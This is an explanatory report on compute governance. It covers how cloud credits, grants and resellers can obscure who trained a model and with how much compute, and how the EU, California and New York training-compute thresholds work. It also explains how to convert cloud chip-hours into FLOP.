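# Evasion of Compute Governance Through Cloud Credits, Research Grants and Resellers

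## How cloud computing is sold, given away and resold, and who keeps the records

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or compute, used to train and run AI models. Some rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and others apply to suppliers that provide one customer with more than a set amount of capacity. Both kinds require someone to keep count. Most developers rent their compute, so the count starts with cloud companies' records. But a cloud company may also give compute away, a university may award it for research, and a reseller may buy it and sell it on. Compute obtained in these ways can be left out of a total or recorded under someone else's name, whether through evasion or ordinary bookkeeping.

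### Why regulators count compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, chips process text, images or other data, compare the model's output with the data, and adjust the numbers to bring the next output a little closer. This arithmetic is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as a multiplication or an addition. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's later Grok 4.

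A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies to a model, a developer or a supplier. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the best-known American threshold, 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a developer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to reach that threshold, assuming a utilization of 34%, meaning that the workload achieves 34% of the chips' peak speed. The estimate is rough, because an H100 peaks near 10^15 operations per second (FLOP/s), which would put the total closer to 1.6 × 10^26. Using that many chips for 90 days amounts to about 130 million chip-hours, the usual unit of cloud billing (one AI chip used for one hour).

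FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures its speed, and rules use both. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats the total over a period as the suitable measure for a training threshold, and the capacity a customer has at a given moment as the suitable measure for a cap on what a supplier may provide. US export controls use their own measure of speed, total processing performance (TPP). Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of a group of chips.

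*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, gives four reasons for tracking computing power. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, suppliers can deny users access to physical machines, the quantities are easy to measure, and a handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. Access to data and algorithms is much harder to restrict. Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The expense of training also keeps the number of large customers small. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs at the frontier have been rising 3.5-fold a year.

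Outsiders also cannot accurately count the compute used to train a model. When Epoch AI looked for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, it found 33 and could not rule out another 22. Where developers had published too little, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for research on trends but not for telling a company that it has broken a rule, so the supplier's records matter.

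Some critics question the use of compute as a yardstick. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the argument that powerful open-weight models have made controls at the cloud partly obsolete, since anyone can download such a model and run it without going through one of the few big cloud providers. A customer's total chip-hours also give only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, which may be far smaller. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models.

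### How developers rent it

Cloud computing is usually sold as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where the customer rents processing, storage and networks and runs its own software on them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61% of the wider cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), though newer firms that specialize in AI chips were among the fastest growers.

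Computing at this level commonly passes through more than one supplier. SpaceX, which builds data centers for its own AI models, rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and to Google, which is itself a cloud provider. The company whose model is running also doesn't always pay for the computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to their own cloud customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic paid for the computing behind those sales, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not. These arrangements are not evasion, but they make payment records a poor guide to who used the chips.

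### One chip-hour, four ways

In the simplest case, a developer who wants an H100 for an hour opens an account with a cloud provider, gives a name, an address and a bank card, picks a machine and runs its software. The provider logs which hardware the account rented and for how long, for billing. It usually also holds IP addresses, device details, and the data on power draw and network traffic that its engineers use to keep the cluster healthy. It does not look at the customer's code or data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law review note, describes how customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can encrypt their data with keys that the provider never holds. The provider can therefore only infer the type of workload, such as training a model or running one for users, from the hardware and its behavior.

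A developer can pay for cloud computing with credits, which the provider issues and accepts in place of money. Providers give credits to startups, researchers and the AI companies they invest in. The provider meters chip use the same way as for a paying customer, but the credit cancels the charge. A count of chip-hours will therefore include this use, while an estimate based on revenue will miss it.

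A compute grant is computing time that a public body, university or company awards for research. An applicant states a purpose, a panel approves an allocation, and the research group uses it on a public supercomputer or a commercial cloud. The grant body knows most about the purpose, while the machine's operator knows most about the hours used, and these records may be held by different institutions. The award may be in a professor's name even when students and outside partners run the jobs.

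The last route goes through a reseller, a business that obtains capacity from a provider and supplies it to others. Many resellers do this for ordinary reasons, such as offering local billing and support. The provider's customer is the reseller, so the end user, the person or organization that runs the workload, may never give the provider a name. A supplier's checks on who a customer is and who owns it are called know your customer (KYC), a term from banking. A provider's KYC checks can easily stop at the reseller. The end user's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, may be even further removed from the provider.

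| Arrangement | Provider sees | Intermediary sees | Developer sees | Regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid directly | Account holder, payment, chip-hours; infers type of workload | No intermediary | All four | What the provider or developer reports |
| Paid with a credit | Account holder, chip-hours, a credit in place of payment; infers type of workload | Usually no intermediary | All four | The same, but a total drawn from revenue misses the hours |
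| Awarded as a grant | Grant holder or grant body, chip-hours, sometimes no payment; infers type of workload | Grant body: applicant, stated purpose, hours awarded | All four | Little, unless it asks both the grant body and the operator |
| Bought through a reseller | Reseller's name and payment, chip-hours; infers type of workload | Reseller: its customer's stated name, payment, hours sold | All four | The reseller's name, unless the reseller reports too |

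The table gives only a general picture because, as Heim and colleagues note, no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, metering and invoicing usage. Outsiders therefore do not know how a given company records a credit or a reseller's hours. From privacy policies and conversations with providers, Heim and colleagues found that a customer can fake much of the identity information, but that the technical billing data, meaning the hardware and hours used, is very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. The records are therefore more reliable for measuring how much computing was used than for identifying who used it.

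### Three ways for the count to fail

Discussions of evasion tend to run together three failures that need different repairs.

Some uses of cloud computing fall outside the rules. US export controls long restricted the shipment of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, had advised that they did not cover supplying computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and calls the legal position on access through third countries "less settled". A Chinese company that rented such chips abroad may have defeated the purpose of the controls without breaking them. Better record keeping would not have helped, so the remedy was a new rule.

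In other cases the rule applies, but the required information is never reported. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report large training runs but, as Heim and colleagues observe, specified no way to verify their reports. A developer could have failed to report. A provider could also, without bad intent, report a total that leaves out hours paid for with credits. Compute structuring mostly belongs here as well, because a customer divides or alters its workloads so that no single record shows that they crossed a threshold. Even if each provider's records are accurate, nobody has the combined total.

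The remaining failure is use recorded under the wrong name. The hours are in the log, and somebody may even have reported them, but they count toward a reseller, subsidiary or grant holder, so the real user appears to have used little or nothing. Only better knowledge of the customer helps, because the meter is already accurate and auditing it would not reveal the real user.

One case can involve more than one of these. For example, if a reseller's customer trains a model above a threshold, no report follows because the wrong name is on record.

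### Forecast and fact

Much of the worry about compute structuring is based on forecasts by policy researchers. Heim and colleagues wrote that attempts to disguise workloads "may become likely" where a customer has a strong financial, criminal or political motive, and cited the precedent of criminals splitting up bank transactions to avoid automatic reports. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise describe what a hostile customer may try or what a customer refused by one provider could do next. The reasoning is sound enough, since the incentive is obvious and the banking precedent is real, but it does not show how often compute structuring happens.

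Access to restricted chips through resellers and overseas data centers, by contrast, is documented and has already led to a change in the law. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in a distant data center, to stop customers from getting around restrictions through data centers in third countries. Its announcement names no companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule covers access through an intermediary as well as direct access. It has been in force since November 19.

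### Four roles for the provider

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was an early proposal that the US government require providers to check the identity of their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. Heim and colleagues expanded this into four roles for providers in 2024, and a good deal of later work uses their scheme.

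As a *securer*, the provider protects models and data from theft with physical security and network defenses. As a *record keeper*, it collects and stores high-level information on who used its machines and how much. Providers already do much of this for billing, and "Governing Through the Cloud" rates it highly feasible. As a *verifier*, the provider checks whether customers are who they claim to be, whether a workload is really a training run, and how much compute it has used. As an *enforcer*, it acts on those findings by limiting or cutting off a customer's access. Reporting to the government is a separate duty that may accompany any of these roles.

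Verification is the weakest of the four for this purpose. Researchers have trained software to tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But Heim and colleagues point out that researchers in such studies mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and that a 5% error rate may be far too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Finer details, such as which data went into a model, cannot currently be checked without looking at the customer's code or data.

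Some providers also have a conflict of interest because they have close financial ties to the developers they would be checking, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such pairs and want extra outside scrutiny of them.

Their diagrams show an AI company, a provider and a regulator. When a reseller or grant body is also involved, the provider can still meter the chips and switch them off, but the reseller has the customer's name and the grant body has the stated purpose. US rule-makers have tried two ways to close that gap. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify their customers. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects hardware sellers to hold records of a foreign data center's know-your-customer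 checks, including whether Chinese or other restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control its customers.

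## Deciding which rule applies and what it counts

Before comparing a model's training compute with a legal threshold, an analyst has to read the law to find which unit it uses, which stages of the model's development count toward the total, and who has to report. The laws differ enough that one model can be over the European Union's threshold and under California's. Two of the main laws with a threshold for training compute, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, are in force as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

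### The European Union: 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act has special duties for "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can enforce these duties. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

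The duty lies with the company that puts the model on the market. The Act calls that company the "provider", which is not the same as a cloud provider.

The Act counts cumulative training compute. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at its head, include in that total pre-training (the long first stage on a large body of data), the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning (further training to adjust a finished model). A developer who pre-trains on one company's cloud and fine-tunes on another's has to add the compute from both. The guidelines allow an estimate based on either the hardware used or the model's architecture, but cloud records can support only the hardware-based estimate.

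Developers often make smaller versions of a model by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, or by quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge, the compute used for the original model counts toward whether such a version is general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

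The Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. It changed this figure after a public consultation. Several of its earlier examples had used less compute, but academic groups and nonprofits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided they did not represent the models the Act was meant for.

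A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The notice includes the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer can then contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

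### California and New York: 10^26 operations

California's threshold is ten times higher. The law, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) or other material modification the developer makes. Because integer operations also count, a developer can't lower its total by switching to a different number format.

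The law applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train such a model. It therefore covers a company as soon as the company starts a run it expects to be large enough. The law is less clear about companies that fine-tune another company's model. If a small firm uses 10^22 operations to adjust a model that took 2 × 10^26 to train, it is releasing a version of a frontier model, but it probably isn't a frontier developer, because it never used or intended to use enough computing power itself to qualify.

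SB 53 then defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and must report critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

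New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it on December 19 and signed an agreed amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one that has the same 10^26-operation threshold, treatment of fine-tuning and $500 million revenue test as California's law. The New York law applies to models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, with an exception for academic research at the state's universities.

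Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the same two figures. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, most of the duties it imposes begin in 2028, including a yearly independent audit of large developers' safety practices, which neither of the other states requires.

A hypothetical startup with $40 million in revenue trains a model on free cloud credits, using 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model crosses the EU threshold early in pre-training, and the startup should have notified the Commission once it knew this would happen. Neither stage alone crosses California's threshold, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes the startup a frontier developer, though not a large one. If a cloud company with billions in revenue controlled the startup, that company's revenue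 would count too, and the startup would have the full set of duties. A minority stake without control would not have this effect.

### Rules that no longer apply

Much of the writing on compute thresholds dates from 2023 and 2024, and some of the rules it describes have gone.

Executive Order 14110 set separate reporting thresholds for training runs and computing clusters. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster had to report it if its chips were in one data center, connected by a fast network, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. At an H100's peak of about 10^15 operations per second, this is roughly 100,000 chips. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at peak speed, or a little over a month at 34% utilization.

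BIS proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have turned these duties into quarterly reports, but had not made it final when the order was revoked. An earlier proposal under the same order, from January 2024, would have made the cloud provider report instead of the developer. As Lu describes that draft, American providers would have told the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name and address and the "means and source of payment", so the department could have seen when credits paid for a run. Lu objects that the draft depended on what the model could do without settling how anyone would determine that. A provider that can't see inside its customers' workloads would have had to guess whether a model met the test.

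California's first attempt, SB 1047, set thresholds for both training operations and cost. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the bill as it stood in committee, puts them at more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million, with the cost calculated from the average market price of cloud compute when training began. Fine-tuning such a model with 3 × 10^25 operations or more would also have counted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

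### What each kind of threshold does with free compute

These rules use four measures: operations, money spent, capacity supplied and company revenue. They respond very differently when someone gives compute away.

| Measure | Where lawmakers used it | Effect of a credit or discount | Main weakness for the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act as amended | None | The developer usually makes the estimate |
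| Money spent | SB 1047, RAISE Act as first passed | Can erase the cost, unless the rule values compute at a market price | Someone must choose the price |
| Capacity supplied | Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold; the November 2026 remote-access rule, at 12 million aggregate TPP | None | Capacity may be recorded under an intermediary's name |
| Company revenue | SB 53, RAISE Act as amended | None directly, but free compute lets a company with little revenue train a very large model | Revenue is no guide to how much compute a company used |

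Only the spending test needs an extra rule for free compute. At 34% utilization, a run at 10^26 operations takes about 80 million H100 chip-hours, fewer than the 130 million implied by Heim and colleagues' rough estimate. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $160 million. If a cloud company covered the whole bill with credits, the developer would spend nothing, and a law that counted only payments would miss the run despite its size.

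Both bills with a spending test included a pricing method that could cover compute obtained with credits. SB 1047 valued the compute at the average market price, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The RAISE Act as first passed, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "compute cost" similarly, using average published cloud prices in the United States at the start of training. But its definition began with "the cost incurred to pay for compute" before giving the pricing method, so a developer using credits could have argued that it had incurred no cost. The more natural reading is that the published price governed, because otherwise there would have been little reason to include it.

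Even a clear valuation rule leaves room for judgment, and under both bills the developer made the assessment. Large customers negotiate prices well below the published ones, and an average price depends on which chips and cloud companies it includes. At 80 million chip-hours for 10^26 operations, the $100 million threshold works out to about $1.25 per chip-hour, so a model of that size would have escaped the law if the average price fell below that. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed sum buys more operations, so the spending test would have exempted larger and larger models.

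New York's amended RAISE Act drops the original's definition of compute cost, its $100 million test and its valuation rule. It also drops a separate test for distilled models, which applied when the compute cost more than $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment replaced total spending on compute, which the original Act used to define a "large developer", with company revenue. How to price a credit therefore no longer matters under any of the three main laws.

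Counting operations is an improvement for credits, since the count doesn't depend on who paid. But under the revenue test, the companies most likely to train on donated compute, those with strong backers and few customers, are also the most likely to fall under $500 million and have only the lighter duties. If the concern is what a model can do, a startup's model trained on $160 million worth of free compute is as much a concern as a large company's, though legislators may have wanted to spare smaller firms.

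### What is lost when nobody pays

A developer who trains on credits has the same legal duty as one who pays cash, though the evidence differs. The EU, California and New York all count the compute used in training, and none exempts compute that someone else paid for.

When a developer pays for a training run, other parties have records of the payment. The cloud company has an invoice, a bank has a record of the transfer, and an auditor has probably looked at both. If a developer tells a regulator that its model took 3 × 10^25 operations, but its accounts show a $300 million cloud bill for those months, the regulator can ask why the bill is so high. The developer may have spent the money on experiments or on running older models, but it would have to explain that. If credits covered the run, the bill may be zero, which gives the regulator no reason to ask.

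The provider's usage log is still available and is better evidence than an invoice. But it belongs to a company that may have given the credits as part of an investment, and none of these laws requires cloud providers to report their customers' training runs. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers' self-reports may become less reliable as the incentives to obscure them grow. They also found that the EU's then-proposed Act, like the executive order, lacked practical ways to verify these reports, such as random inspections.

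The American state laws give a regulator less to check than EU law does. An EU notification includes a compute estimate and the method behind it. In California and New York, the transparency report must list items such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The two states' bans on false statements concern catastrophic risk and the developer's safety framework, so they probably do not cover a wrong figure for training operations. New York also requires large developers to register their names, addresses, owners and contacts. The statute does not require them to include training compute, though the state office that runs the registry can request more information.

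A company that puts its total at 9 × 10^25 can therefore conclude that the state laws don't apply to it and report nothing. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sensibly advises developers to write a memorandum recording how they classified the model and what they assumed about computing. The attorney general could then request that memorandum, but the Act does not require developers to write one. Illinois's audits are unlikely to help either, because they test whether large developers follow their safety frameworks, and a company that believes it is under the threshold has no framework to audit.

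California's legislature seems to have anticipated some of these problems. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

A more basic criticism of compute thresholds is that the number of operations used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. In his veto message on SB 1047, Governor Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Executive Order 14110 had partly accounted for this a year earlier by setting a much lower threshold for biological models.

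The Commission's own examples show how loose the connection is. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP can fall outside the rules because it only transcribes speech or only plays chess. A compute count can also understate a model's ability. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model from one year to the next. A small distilled model can have much of a large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Some systems also give better answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question, and a training total doesn't include that computing.

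A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, from July 2026, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law written for a few of the richest companies could end up covering much of the industry, including models that may be ordinary by then. The same article describes a recent federal order that avoids this problem. The order, which concerns a voluntary scheme for frontier models, sets no threshold and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

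The usual defense of compute thresholds accepts most of this criticism but treats a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for a closer assessment, which measures their risk. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, but prefers it for now because it combines the model's size and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so a regulator can learn about a model earlier than it could by relying on tests alone, which require a trained model.

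The strength of this defense depends on what happens to a model that the filter lets through. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model, and a developer whose model the filter caught by mistake can contest the presumption. Because errors in both directions can be corrected, a rough first test is tolerable there. California and New York have no such procedure, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside their laws, however dangerous it turns out to be, until the legislature changes the definition. The California legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of SB 53, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against the state laws than against the European one.

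When the threshold is used as a filter, a rough estimate of compute is enough for a model ten times over it, but not for one close to it. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would put a model as large as GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Leaving out compute hours paid for with credits could have the same effect.

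California's reviewers are instructed to look for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify, and they will find that these goals conflict. Revenue is the easiest to verify because companies already keep accounts for other purposes, but a regulator can't learn anything about the model from it. Tests of a model's abilities measure risk most directly, but they come too late for a developer who wants to know before training whether the law applies. A count of operations is simple and can be applied before training, but outsiders will be able to verify it only if someone other than the developer has the usage records and must produce them.

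## Converting cloud usage into operations

Cloud providers' usage records are in chip-hours, but the legal thresholds are in operations, so someone has to convert one into the other. The conversion takes a single line:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

The 3,600 converts hours into seconds. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines uses an equivalent formula, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their average utilization. If the number of chips changed partway through training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in the number format that most developers use for training, so an hour at 35% utilization is about 1.25 × 10^18 operations.

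### Who holds each figure, and how wrong it can be

Cloud providers have records of chip-hours because they bill for them. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill on-demand machines by the second or the hour, and reserved machines by the day or the month. Reserved hours are billed whether or not the customer uses the machine, so a count based on reservations includes idle chips.

Many contracts also price a whole server instead of a chip. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*, a price report from October 2026, converts a lease of 43,000 yuan a month for a server of Nvidia H20 chips into 7.47 yuan per chip-hour, which implies eight chips per server and 720 hours per month. Elapsed time can't be converted into operations without the number of chips. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*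 (2026), a study of software that reads chemical diagrams, gives an estimated 370 to 410 hours for its training runs but no utilization, partly because calculating it would have required a verified number of chips.

If the usage record names the chip, anyone can look up its peak speed in the manufacturer's data sheet. Peak speeds differ widely. Nvidia's B200, a generation newer than the H100, peaks at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure used in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on Thomson Reuters' legal AI models. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E peaks at 1.23 × 10^14 FLOP/s, according to *Piccolo* (2026), whose developers trained on the chip. At peak speed, one B200 hour equals about 18 hours on the Alibaba chip, so a total that combines hours from both can't be converted into operations.

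Chips also run faster on shorter numbers. Halving the length typically doubles the speed, according to *Training compute thresholds*, a study published by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. If a provider assumes the usual 16-bit numbers and the customer trained in 8-bit, the provider's figure for peak speed will be half what it should be. When chips run jobs in different formats at once, the study recommends assuming the shortest one, which may overstate the total.

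Utilization is the hardest figure to determine. A chip rarely runs near its peak speed, because it has to wait for data from memory and for other calculations to finish. The Joint Research Centre study gives 20% to 60% as the typical range for training language models. The developer can measure utilization by comparing the text its system processes per second with the hardware's maximum. The provider may be able to estimate it from the chips' built-in counters, from the data moving through their memory or, more roughly, from power draw. The built-in counters include some operations that the Commission lets developers leave out, such as recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Monitoring software may report only the share of time a chip is busy, which can be close to 100% while the chip does arithmetic at a third of its peak speed.

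*Thomson* shows how much the utilization estimate matters. Its developers used the Commission's formula and estimated utilization separately for each stage of training, from 85% for further pre-training on long documents down to 35% for the first stage of reinforcement learning. The larger model took 87,842 B200 chip-hours, or 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP at the estimated rates. The same hours would give 7.1 × 10^23 at full peak speed and about 2.1 × 10^23 at a flat 30%, a common sort of assumption. The stage figures are uncertain because the developers measured them on a smaller model, and the 35% has a spread of 16.5 percentage points either way. The 85% is far above the Joint Research Centre's range, so a regulator would want to know how they measured it.

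### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains on H100s with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, achieves 35% utilization, pays $3 per chip-hour, and uses every billed hour for the training run. Reaching 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7.9 million chip-hours and costs about $24 million. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as many chip-hours and costs ten times as much.

The $3 is close to a recent market price. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), an article in a Chinese-language American newspaper, cites figures from the price tracker Silicon Data showing that H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August. Published on-demand prices can be much higher. Nebius, an AI cloud company, raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The table uses both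 prices, the more exact peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and the two ends of the Joint Research Centre's utilization range.

| Utilization | H100 chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Cost at $3 | Cost at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0 million | $42 million | $63 million |
| 35% | 8.0 million | $24 million | $36 million |
| 60% | 4.7 million | $14 million | $21 million |

A run of 10^26 FLOP on these chips would therefore cost between $140 million and $630 million. On B200s at 35% utilization, 10^25 FLOP would take 3.5 million chip-hours, or about $20 million at the $5.50 to $5.80 an hour that Silicon Data reported in August.

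### Why the bill is a poor starting point

A developer's accountants already have its cloud invoices, but an analyst who knows only the total spent must assume a price per chip-hour to convert it into operations. Suppose a developer spent $24 million on H100 time, and the analyst assumes 35% utilization. At $3 per chip-hour, the total implies almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. At $4.50 it implies 6.6 × 10^24, and at January's price of about $2 it implies 1.5 × 10^25. The assumed price therefore determines whether the estimate falls above or below the EU threshold.

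Published price indexes don't settle the matter. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, while the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reported a 54% rise from the same rental data.

The price a customer pays can be even further from the market price. A credit can reduce the bill to nothing. A committed-spend discount gives the customer a lower rate for promising to spend a set sum, often over several years. World Journal notes that customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years pay less than the current market rate. Subsidies have a similar effect. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* found a rental company charging 1.92 yuan an hour for an Nvidia 4090, a gaming card that also runs AI software, while a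 university charged 1.2 yuan for the same card.

Bundled services can make a bill overstate AI chip use, because the bill also covers ordinary processors, memory, storage and support. Nebius raised its price for one type of server memory by about 41% on the same day it raised its chip prices, so a customer's bill could rise without any increase in AI chip-hours.

None of these changes affects how many hours the chips ran, so the better starting point is the provider's metered usage before credits or discounts, along with each machine's chip model, number of chips, and start and stop times.

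To estimate the operations behind a particular output from metered hours, a provider also needs to know each job's utilization and purpose. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a small project that built a body of synthetic training text, and reports the hours for every related job on the cluster. The jobs took 16,044 H100 chip-hours, of which 6,145 went into producing the final text. Assuming 20% utilization, the paper estimates that this final production took 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A provider that had only the total hours and assumed peak speed would have estimated 5.7 × 10^22, about 13 times as much.

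The same project also used computing that chip-hour meters on its cluster could not have recorded. The researchers made about 42,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to create examples for training their text generators. The calls ran on Google's hardware, so the researchers could measure this usage only in calls and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly lists $2,800 in payments for outside models alongside its chip-hours. Converting tokens or dollars into operations requires knowing a good deal about the outside model. The amounts here are tiny, but the problem would be serious for a developer who bought most of its training data this way.

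Metered hours work best for estimating operations when the customer rents whole machines. For reserved machines, the provider should list idle hours separately. A provider that bills for a managed service per job or per token would have to look up the chip-hours in its internal records. Heim and colleagues also want companies to count the compute they supply to themselves, since a developer that owns its data centers may never receive a bill.

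### Which compute belongs to a run

Only part of the usage a cloud meter records goes into any one model. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Joint Research Centre study proposes a narrower test, under which a computation counts only if it updated the final model or created inputs that depended on the model's current state. It would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20% of the total.

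| Activity | Commission guidelines | Joint Research Centre study |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Exploratory experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data | Count, unless the data is public | Leave out, unless the data is specific to the model in training |
| Training a separate model that scores outputs | Leave out | Usually leave out, but count the compute for running it |

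The Commission's rule and the study differ most on synthetic data. Under the rule, a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. If the experiment fails and the developer discards all the data, none of the compute counts. The study would exclude the compute for most synthetic data because developers can reuse the data for other models, though it acknowledges that the Act's recitals suggest otherwise.

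The annex doesn't cover runs that crash. Developers usually save a copy of the model at intervals and restart from the latest one. The operations up to that copy shaped the final model, so they should count, but those between the copy and the crash probably shouldn't.

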